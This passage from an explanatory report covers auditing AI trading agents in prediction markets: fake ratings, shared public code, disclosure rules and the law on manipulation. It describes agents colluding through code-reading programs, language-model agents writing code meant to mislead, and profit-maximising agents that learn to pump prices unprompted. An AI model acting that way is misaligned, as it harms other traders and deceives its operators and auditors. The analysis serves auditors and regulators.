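The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still do so from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable Sybil accounts. An auditor should therefore recalculate a Foresight Arena agent's score from its recorded predictions instead of relying on an average in the registry.

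Registrations can also make control of agents look more concentrated than it is. Olas, a platform with open-source trading agents, held 605 identities in a single contract on Base, each linked to a separate service. Xiong and colleagues note that a platform can register agents without operating them, so an auditor who treated the contract's address as the operator could wrongly attribute hundreds of services to one operator. The registrations also don't show whether any of those services runs Olas's published code.

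ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so a buyer can attach new code to an old track record. Before relying on that record, an auditor should check when the identity was last transferred and which version of the code was in use for each forecast.

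## How public code changes what operators and rivals do

Auditors, rival traders and anyone looking for an agent to copy can read published code, and other agents may read it before deciding how to trade. Publication exposes shared logic and known biases, which should discourage an operator from faking a consensus. But it also gives agents with different owners new ways to end up agreeing.

### What outsiders can do with the code

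If fifty agents load the same starting estimate, anyone who compares their code can find it in an afternoon. Rivals can then trade against any bias it causes. Suppose an agent pushes a price from 50 to 70 cents. A rival thinks the agent is equally likely to have real news, which would make a share worth 70 cents, or to be biased, which would leave it worth 50. She values a share at 60 cents, so she stops selling when the price falls to 60. If the agent's code shows that it bought because of a fixed starting estimate, she can keep selling until the price returns to 50. This fits Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders cancel out whatever part of a manipulation they expect.

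The risk of exposure deters only operators who must publish the code they actually run. If publication is voluntary, an operator planning to fake a consensus can refuse, and the refusal is weak evidence of such a plan because honest operators with valuable code will refuse too.

### Copies with different owners

Once an agent's code is public, strangers can run it. Suppose 20 forecasters work separately, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.1. Together they carry as much information as 6.9 independent forecasters. If ten of them switch to the same public agent, and the correlation among those ten rises to 0.7, the group carries only as much information as 3.6 independent forecasters. The average forecast draws on less independent information, though it may still become more accurate if the public agent is much better than the methods it replaced.

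Copying also makes identical code much weaker evidence of common control. When two accounts run the same unpublished program, they probably share an owner, or the code leaked from one to the other. Suppose instead that 200 people each run one copy of a public agent and one operator runs 20. Only 190 of the 24,090 possible pairs among these 220 accounts, or 0.8%, share an owner. The operator's accounts look like those of 20 more customers, so an auditor has to check funding and registration records to find them.

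### Trading ahead of a predictable agent

Suppose Yes shares cost 50 cents in an LMSR market with b = 100. An agent with public code is set to buy Yes shares at noon, until the price reaches 60 cents, if a certain poll shows a lead. The poll comes out at 11:50 and shows one. A rival who has read the code buys 20 shares for about $10.50, which moves the price to 55 cents. At noon the agent buys another 20 or so, paying an average of 57.5 cents instead of 55. The rival then sells her shares for about $11.50. She makes about $1 whether or not the event happens, and the price ends at 55 cents instead of 60.

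Her trades made the price less accurate if the agent was right about the poll, and removed half of the distortion if it was biased. Either way, the agent's operator loses money and will probably respond by adding random delays or keeping some settings private. An auditor can then learn less from the published code about what the agent does.

The code also shows which sources an agent relies on. If fifty strangers run copies that read the same news feed, one false story in that feed can shift the trades or forecasts of all fifty accounts at once. Whoever planted the story would create an apparent consensus without controlling any of the accounts, so a check for common ownership would not detect the manipulation.

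### Programs that read each other

Publishing code also lets programs base their behaviour on each other's code. Suppose operators A and B both know that a contract is too cheap. Each can hold back, buying slowly to keep the price low, or compete for the shares. Their profits after costs are below, in thousands of dollars, with A's first. The numbers come from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

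| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A competes | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A earns 3 by competing and 2 by holding back. If B competes, A earns 0 by competing and −1 by holding back. A therefore earns more by competing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both compete and earn nothing, and the price quickly reflects what they know.

Now suppose each operator submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. Both submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and competes otherwise. The two programs match, so both hold back and each operator earns 2. If A submits anything else, B's program competes and A earns at most 0. Neither operator can gain by changing programs, so the pair is in equilibrium, and the price stays too low. The operators exchanged no messages and played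 only once, so neither could punish cheating in a later round.

Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-code program to a 1984 paper. Submitting programs that always compete is also an equilibrium, so public code makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The identity test requires identical code, not just the same strategy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same strategy compete if one operator writes theirs in C++ and the other in Python. This would make accidental cooperation unlikely among programs that people write separately, but it matters much less when many traders in a market have downloaded the same agent.

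### Programs that look for proofs

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that can cooperate without identical code. Its main example is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". In the trading game, DUPOC searches for a mathematical proof, no longer than k characters, that the other program will hold back. If it finds one, it holds back too; otherwise it competes.

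It isn't obvious what happens when two copies meet, because each holds back only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the search would fail. In fact both programs hold back when k is large enough. Let p be the statement that a DUPOC holds back against its own copy, and let □ₖp mean that a proof of p exists with at most k characters. The program's code guarantees that

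□ₖp → p

because finding such a proof is what makes the program hold back. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that when a proof system can establish this implication for all large k, it can also prove p itself. That proof is short enough for both programs to find.

Rivals can't exploit a DUPOC, because a sound proof system can't prove that a program will hold back when it is going to compete. A DUPOC also competes against a program that would have held back but whose code is too tangled to analyse. Operators who want a DUPOC to cooperate therefore have a reason to write readable code, which auditors would normally welcome.

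A program's code can also mislead readers about how it will behave. A program that holds back unless it can prove that its opponent will compete looks more cooperative than a DUPOC, yet two copies of it compete with each other. So an auditor should run agents against each other as well as read their code.

Searching through every possible proof takes far too long in practice, although Critch and colleagues suggest that better search methods could fix this. A program can instead simulate its opponent. With a small probability ε it holds back without running a simulation, and otherwise it copies what the simulated opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this is easy to implement and works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret. With ε = 0.05, two such programs need about 20 runs on average to finish. With three programs, each run starts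 1.9 new ones on average, so in the simplest version the number of runs can grow without end.

### How much the programs have to see

Real programs will often have access to only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues tested this situation with a library of eight small programs. Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with was high enough. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more profitable programs became more common.

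When the programs required 80% of the probability, cooperation depended sharply on transparency. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome with 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity removed, but at 48% full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required only 50%, the threshold was 7% or 14%, depending on the kind of information they received. These figures apply to eight programs playing one game, and some depend on an assumption about which proofs the programs can find. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

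The same paper has a more general result that matters more for disclosure. If both operators can change what their programs do without changing what the other program sees, and neither chooses programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the trading example, this means both operators compete.

Published code that nobody has verified is a poor basis for conditional cooperation, because the operator may be running something else. Reproducible builds and remote attestation let an auditor confirm that the published code is what is running, but if the results are public, would-be colluders can confirm it too. An organiser can get verified code without helping rivals collude by having the attestations sent to the auditor instead of posting them in a public registry.

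### Language models as readers of code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategies from code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden and 84% with every name scrambled. Renaming evidently does little to hide a strategy, and current models are probably more accurate. But these programs contained their full strategies, and an agent's code doesn't if a language model chooses its forecasts.

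In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The model GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no link to the opponent's code. Outright copying was occasional and came mainly from agents told to avoid deception. Agents told to deceive where it helped tried most often to exploit their opponents and sometimes wrote code meant to mislead its reader, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

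The results for cooperation were mixed. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated long-run competition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In a second game, about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both. Both games had two players, and neither was a market. The experiments therefore show that language models can react to published code, but they don't measure how much this would move a price.

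### Why one operator gains little

A single operator who owns both programs in the trading example can set both to hold back. Publishing the code doesn't make this easier, and it may let outsiders discover the arrangement. Programs that read each other's code are dangerous mainly when they belong to separate operators, who otherwise couldn't trust each other to keep to a plan.

A single operator with twenty accounts could benefit by publishing an agent that holds back only when it meets verified copies of itself. This gives strangers a reason to adopt the agent. Auditors should look closely at any code that fetches or compares other agents' programs, since an ordinary forecaster rarely needs to do either.

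Other traders also limit conditional cooperation. A third trader who knows the contract is too cheap can buy it and take most of the profit that A and B were trying to share. The two programs are therefore most likely to distort a price when few other people understand the event. They also need to identify each other's orders, which is easier on a venue that publishes account addresses.

### The failure of Regulation AT

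No US regulator has required trading firms to publish their code, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, tried to secure access to it. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which was aimed at disruptions rather than hidden common control. According to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), the CFTC was worried about events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes.

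Firms would have had to keep a repository of their trading code, with a record of who made each important change, when and why. Lawyers who opposed the rule wrote in Markets Media that the CFTC and the Department of Justice could have obtained the code without a subpoena. One objection in another Markets Media commentary was that such code often takes years and millions of dollars to develop.

The revised proposal, CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), was much narrower. It would have covered about 120 firms. The regulator could have seen code only through a subpoena or a "special call" that the commissioners had approved, under procedures to protect confidentiality. The trade association FIA (2016) still objected to the source-code requirement and questioned the special call.

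The revision also addressed firms that couldn't see the code they licensed from vendors. They would have had to obtain a certificate of compliance from the vendor and check its accuracy, and they would still have been responsible for producing the code if the CFTC demanded it. Operators who rent a closed language model are in a similar position today, because they can hand over their prompts but not the model.

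In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the whole proposal. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (CFTC, 2020) also ruled out making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the access rule a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its risk controls were worth keeping.

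The vote shows how strongly firms resist even limited access to their code, but not that confidential access is unworkable. The CFTC never tried it, and the proposal also contained unpopular rules on registration and risk controls. A subpoena lets the regulator examine a particular firm's code, but finding shared logic requires routinely comparing code across many firms, most of which are under no suspicion. This may be easier for a private venue, which can require disclosure to open an account.

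### Which disclosure rule suits which market

If the code is fully public, nobody has to trust the auditor. Researchers and rivals can look for problems the organiser never considered, and readers can check how many different methods produced a figure. Full publication works best in a forecasting tournament with small prizes and sealed entries, where nobody can trade ahead of a forecast and the code has little commercial value. The organiser should count agents that run the same public code as one source, even if they have different owners. Publishing the code after entries close prevents copying and conditional strategies in that round, though not in the next.

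An auditor with confidential access can compare every operator's code, including code they would never publish, without giving rivals anything to copy, exploit or condition their own strategies on. A confidential audit is probably the best choice for a real-money market with a small number of informed operators, where conditional cooperation could do the most damage. The auditor can publish a summary, such as "these fifty accounts run eight different programs", and keep the programs private. But the public has to depend on the auditor's competence and honesty. The auditor must not trade, because it holds everyone's strategies, and a leak would give rivals all the code.

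Secrecy protects the incentive to do research. Suppose a forecasting method costs $200,000 to develop and earns $50,000 a month. Its operator breaks even after four months, but if publication lets rivals copy the method after one, the operator may never recover the cost and won't pay to develop another. The price then lacks information that the operator's trades would have added. Secrecy also keeps programs from basing their decisions on each other's code. It makes most sense in a heavily traded market where many well-funded traders can judge the event independently, and where readers care about the price's accuracy rather than how many people support it. Such a market can let operators keep their code secret and still require every account to name its owner.

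## Acting on a finding: correcting the figure and applying the law

Once an organiser has good evidence that several accounts share an operator or a method, correcting the published figure is urgent because people may be relying on it today. Action against the accounts can wait for stronger evidence.

### Correcting an average

In the earlier pool of 20 honest forecasts at 0.40 and one operator's ten at 0.90, counting the ten as one forecast lowers the mean from 0.567 to 0.424. If the operator's agents disagree, their average counts as the one forecast. The organiser should also correct the number of forecasters from 30 to 21, since readers use it to judge how much support the figure has. An organiser who concludes that the operator meant to mislead can leave the operator's forecasts out, which gives a mean of 0.40.

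The result depends on how many accounts the organiser has linked. With only six of the ten linked, the pool appears to have 25 independent forecasters and the mean is 0.50. Until the organiser can explain the other four, it's more honest to publish 0.50 as provisional.

An organiser can make most of this correction without proving who owns the accounts. Suppose the ten accounts belong to strangers who run the same agent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The ten accounts then carry about as much information as 1.37 independent forecasters. If the other 20 are independent, giving the group that much weight produces a mean of 0.432, almost the same as the mean from treating the ten as one owner. The organiser can therefore publish a correction as soon as they know the correlation, without accusing anyone.

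Honest forecasters may also have reacted to the false figure. If five of the 20 moved from 0.40 to 0.50 after seeing the published 0.567, merging the ten accounts into one leaves a mean of 0.448. The organiser can use the forecasts those five made before the ten accounts joined, provided no real news has arrived since. Pools with sealed entries avoid this problem.

### Why a traded price needs a range

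In a market, nearly everyone has seen the false signal and many have traded on it. Suppose an operator pushes an LMSR price from 50 to 70 cents by buying 84.7 Yes shares, with b = 100. Other traders doubt the new price and sell until they have reversed half the move in log-odds, which lowers the price to 60.4 cents. If an auditor then subtracts the operator's 84.7 shares from the total, the price becomes 39.6 cents. Nobody in this example thinks the event is that unlikely; the price is too low because the subtraction removes the operator's purchase but keeps the sales made in response to it.

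If other traders instead follow the operator and buy 40 more shares, the price rises to 77.7 cents. Subtracting the operator's shares then gives 59.9 cents, which is too high. The auditor would have to know what everyone else would have done without the push, and trading records don't contain that. Correcting a price from an order book is harder still, because completed trades don't show offers that traders may have cancelled or withheld.

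Cancelling the operator's trades has the same weakness, and it also takes shares away from the people on the other side. Publishing a range with a warning is more accurate. The range might run from the last price before the suspicious buying to the current price, widened to include independent forecasts and prices on other venues. A notice could read, "Between 50 and 60 cents. Accounts that may share an owner made 45% of net purchases since Tuesday." If there has been real news since Tuesday, the earlier price is out of date and the range should be wider. Prices on other venues may be distorted too, because traders who profit from price differences between venues can spread the distortion.

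Waiting for the price to recover may not be enough, because more than half of the price change caused by the pushes in Rasooly and Rozzi's main Manifold experiment probably remained after 60 days. The venue should also mark the affected period in its price history, so that researchers don't later treat those prices as ordinary.

A warning can itself move the price. Somebody could sell Yes shares, report the buyers anonymously and profit when the venue publishes a warning and the price falls. Venues should decide in advance what evidence triggers a warning, and bar staff who know about a pending one from trading.

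### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a venue needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a group of accounts is under undisclosed common control, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (H + B)

If wrongly suspending a group does nine times as much harm as rightly suspending one does good, the venue should be more than 90% sure before it suspends. A confidential letter asking who owns the accounts does little harm. If its benefit is nine times its harm, a 10% suspicion is enough to send it. The venue has to choose these values itself, but the formula shows why a single statistical test, which can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones, may justify a letter but not a suspension.

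| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Similar trades or forecasts, with no other link | Confidential inquiry |
| Similar behaviour plus a separate link, such as shared funding | Combined position limit or combined weight while the inquiry continues |
| Confirmed common control that the operator hid, against the rules | Suspension, with an appeal |
| Signs of deception or self-dealing, such as false names or prearranged trades | Referral to a regulator |

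An inquiry should ask for things an honest owner can easily supply, such as registration documents, the source of funds and the name of the product the agents run on. Customers who use the same trading product can clear themselves this way. The French trader of 2024 agreed with Polymarket not to open more accounts without notice, another mild measure that didn't depend on proving bad intent.

A combined limit is easy to reverse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Suspension is harder to undo, and a badly planned suspension can distort the price again. If the venue in the LMSR example forced the operator to sell all 84.7 shares at once, the price would fall from 60.4 to 39.6 cents. Blocking new purchases and letting the operator sell gradually or hold the shares until the event is decided would do less damage.

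The venue should save order logs, login records and correspondence from the first inquiry onward, because a regulator may need them years later. It doesn't have to finish every step before making a referral, and clear evidence of prearranged trades is enough to justify one, even on the first day.

### Cartel law and one owner's agents

When one person owns all the agents, cartel law usually doesn't apply, even if the agents coordinate their trades to distort a price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and a conspiracy needs at least two parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under this section, because they have the same interests. Twenty programs with one owner are even less separate than those companies,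 because the programs aren't legal persons.

EU law reaches a similar result. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices" between undertakings, its term for businesses and other economic actors. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), the Court of Justice treated the pen maker Parker and its subsidiaries as a single economic unit, because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide how they acted in the market. The cartel rules therefore did not apply to Parker's instructions to them.

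Separate owners can't escape these rules just by sharing a company or a server. The 32 teams of the National Football League licensed their logos through one jointly run company, but the Supreme Court held in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) that Section 1 still applied because the teams remained separate businesses with separate interests. An auditor should ask whether the people behind a set of trading agents also have separate interests. If twenty people each fund an account and keep its profits, they remain separate owners even if one program runs all the accounts.

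Separate owners can also break the law through shared software without talking to each other. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or produced other evidence against the presumption. Sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. By analogy, customers of a trading agent face more legal risk if its developer tells them that all copies will hold back from competing than if the copies happen to make similar trades.

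### Eleven traders and one clearing account

A UK case shows how much depends on whether the traders are separate. In 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed a three-year investigation into eleven people who traded futures, mainly in energy, through the same "trading arcade". According to the legal-news site Mondaq, they generally traded their own money but belonged to one group, held sub-accounts under a master clearing account and pooled funds to cover risk. Two were trainees supervised by another trader.

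The FCA suspected the traders of sharing their positions, recent orders and intentions, and of coordinating their strategies. Allegedly, they sometimes planned together, and at other times one trader described a move and others confirmed that they would follow it. Traders in an anonymous order book can learn from such messages what some of their competitors are about to do.

The traders gave commitments that bind them for five years. They may not share or accept this kind of information, with narrow exceptions such as supervising trainees. They must take annual training, report to the FCA each year and pay £1 million to a UK hardship fund. The FCA accepted these terms without deciding whether anyone had broken the law.

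It treated the eleven as separate undertakings, although according to Mondaq's commentary they might have had an arguable case that they were a single economic unit, given the shared account and pooled funds. If one person had owned eleven agents with the same sub-accounts, the same messages would have been one business's internal notes. So a cartel investigator needs to establish who owned the money and kept the gains before examining the messages.

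The case also shows the limits of enforcement. Media outlets reported that the traders made $630 million to $700 million in April 2020, when US oil futures fell below zero. The £1 million payment is a tiny fraction of that, but the FCA said it exceeded the largest possible fine, because the law caps fines at 10% of turnover.

US court filings and media reports also describe a different kind of alleged misconduct, in which the traders bought contracts that would settle at the day's closing price, then sold heavily just before the close to push that price down. The FCA didn't pursue this as market manipulation. A class action in Illinois alleges both market manipulation and antitrust conspiracy, and was still under way when Mondaq's article appeared.

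### Wash trading and manipulation

Rules on wash trading and manipulation fit a single operator better because they don't require two parties with separate interests. Section 4c(a) of the US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits wash sales, fictitious sales and trades used to record a price that isn't genuine. A trade between two of an operator's own accounts is a strong sign of a wash sale, but the authorities must also show that the operator intended to avoid taking a genuine market position.

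Two accounts with one owner can trade with each other by accident. The Chicago exchange operator CME advises traders that matching orders from independent decision-makers aren't wash trades if nobody arranged the match and neither side knew of the other's order. An operator whose agents are isolated from each other could make that argument, but it would be hard to believe if the same two accounts had traded back and forth ninety times.

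Fifty accounts that all buy from the public aren't wash trading, because every purchase puts the operator's money at risk. Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted under the same Act, is more relevant. It prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in connection with futures, swaps and certain other contracts. The authorities don't have to prove that the scheme produced an artificial price.

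They do have to prove some deception, and using several accounts probably isn't enough by itself, because large traders in ordinary markets routinely split orders to hide their size. The case is much stronger if the operator registers accounts in other people's names or publicly cites "fifty independent traders" as evidence for a forecast. A venue regulated by the CFTC can make enforcement easier by requiring a signed declaration of ownership, because the Act also makes it a crime to lie wilfully to a registered exchange carrying out its official duties.

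In the EU, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument. An annex lists trades that don't change beneficial ownership as one indicator of manipulation. A crowd of fake buyers could plausibly count as a misleading signal about demand, though the operator's lawyer would reply that both the purchases and the demand were real.

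Article 12 applies only if the contract is a financial instrument within the regulation's scope. Several European authorities have treated Polymarket as gambling, and gambling law may have different rules on manipulation, or none. A tournament without contract trading is outside these provisions. Its organiser has to rely on the entry rules, and on general fraud law if somebody wins a prize by deception. The organiser therefore has good reason to define common control in the rules and reserve the right to merge accounts or withhold prizes.

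### When no human designed the strategy

Suppose an operator tells twenty agents only to maximise profit. The agents discover that a burst of purchases in a thin market raises the price and attracts other buyers, and they start selling to those buyers at the higher price. The operator never asked for this and may not know about it.

The CFTC's rule against price manipulation, Rule 180.2, is difficult to apply here because the authorities must prove a specific intent to create an artificial price, and the only person involved had no such intent. Rule 180.1 also covers recklessness, meaning conduct so careless that it's hard to believe the person was unaware of the danger. An operator who has never seen the agents behave this way might not have been reckless. If the venue sends a letter with charts of the trades and the operator leaves the program running, the argument for recklessness becomes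 much stronger, so the first inquiry can matter later in court even if the operator's answer is unhelpful.

Prompts and settings can also reveal intent. An instruction to "keep Yes above 70 cents" would be damaging evidence. The agents' written reasoning is less reliable, since Tran and Yu found it was a poor guide to whether agents would retaliate against a rival.

Courts have rarely had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing and running the program. But the program was deterministic, so it always responded to the same inputs in the same way. The programmer of a language-model agent can't foresee its choices nearly as well.

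Article 12 depends less on state of mind, because its ban on misleading signals is based on the effect of the trades. A trader can still defend them by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. EU rules on criminal penalties require intent, so the administrative route is probably more practical against an operator who left its agents unsupervised.

UK regulators have tried to settle in advance who is responsible for AI systems at authorised firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought it. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had already warned in 2024 that heads of trading would answer for their systems. These duties are less useful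 against a private individual with twenty wallets, who has no compliance department and no licence to lose.

### What regulators said in late 2026

Regulators did discuss coordinated agents that autumn, mostly as a threat to financial stability. Hall warned in November that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In the United States, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr listed collusion and market manipulation among the risks of AI in trading (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

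Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee, in its November assessment, saw a danger that deposits and investments could move faster when many agents respond to similar information, even if each agent does what its owner intended. This is the problem of shared logic on a larger scale. The committee thought that critical parts of the financial system still made limited use of such agents, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

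A survey by the Bank and the FCA supports that view. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures describe 105 participating firms, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Before agents control much real money, such simulations could test whether the agents coordinate.

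Four UK regulators, including the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority, issued a joint statement on 30 October about how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) presents the statement as part of their preparation for wider use of such agents. According to Poultney's (2026) summary, the regulators hold that organisations remain responsible for the autonomous agents they deploy. On 16 November the same regulators sent ministers a letter, published by DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect of firms that sell personal agents.

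The FCA wasn't asking for new powers over AI at that point, according to Legal 500. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had been more doubtful in June. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and considered it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. The two positions are compatible, because the law can hold an operator responsible for every agent while supervisors struggle to find out which agents belong to that operator.

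Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A prediction market that collected the same three facts could group accounts by owner without inferring ownership from wallet records.

### Polymarket's investigations and the gaps between venues

Venues do much of the everyday enforcement. Polymarket's head of investigations, Shana Bautista, told NPR that the company had investigated "dozens" of bets related to the US midterm elections by late October 2026 (*Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, 2026). An unnamed person familiar with the cases said the company had referred at least two to the CFTC. The investigations concerned insider trading and manipulation, and NPR doesn't report that any involved AI agents.

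Bautista gave a hypothetical example of how she would recognise someone trying to move an election market. The person might open several accounts in short bursts and place trades close together from new wallets, and the same device identifiers might appear across four or five accounts. A shared device would be weaker evidence against an operator of AI agents than against a person with one phone, because the agents may all run on rented servers.

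Bautista also said that her team could potentially identify the people involved in every case it had worked on. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it doesn't cover groups that the system never flagged. Her 16-person team receives hundreds of alerts a day. At 300 a day, each member would handle about 19, so many alerts probably get only a brief look. Polymarket doesn't disclose its thresholds, which makes evasion harder but prevents anyone else from estimating its error rates.

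Such systems may not always work. Kalshi said in July that it had blocked dozens of campaign staff from trading on elections, but at least one staffer showed NPR records of trades made despite the block.

No single venue can see everything an operator does. Suppose an operator buys Yes shares through ten accounts on Polymarket and ten on Kalshi. Prices rise on both, and a reader who compares the two venues takes their agreement as confirmation. Each venue can find at most ten of the accounts, and neither can discover from its records that the same operator moved both prices.

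*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, offers a framework for such gaps. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One operator's own agents belong to the first category. A venue with binding rules for its participants resembles the second, and wallets that trade through public infrastructure without such rules are closer to the third. As an agent moves from the first to the third, control passes from the organisation that deployed it to shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

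The framework doesn't examine cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, so it is more useful for honest organisations than for catching an operator who lies about ownership. Its division of responsibility still helps, because an operator can log every agent's actions and each venue can link the accounts it hosts, but joining the two sets of records requires a regulator or a formal agreement between venues. Venues that verify their customers could send encrypted identifiers to a common supervisor, which would tell the venues when one owner held large positions on several exchanges. For pseudonymous wallets, the supervisor would first need the withdrawal records of the crypto exchanges that funded them.
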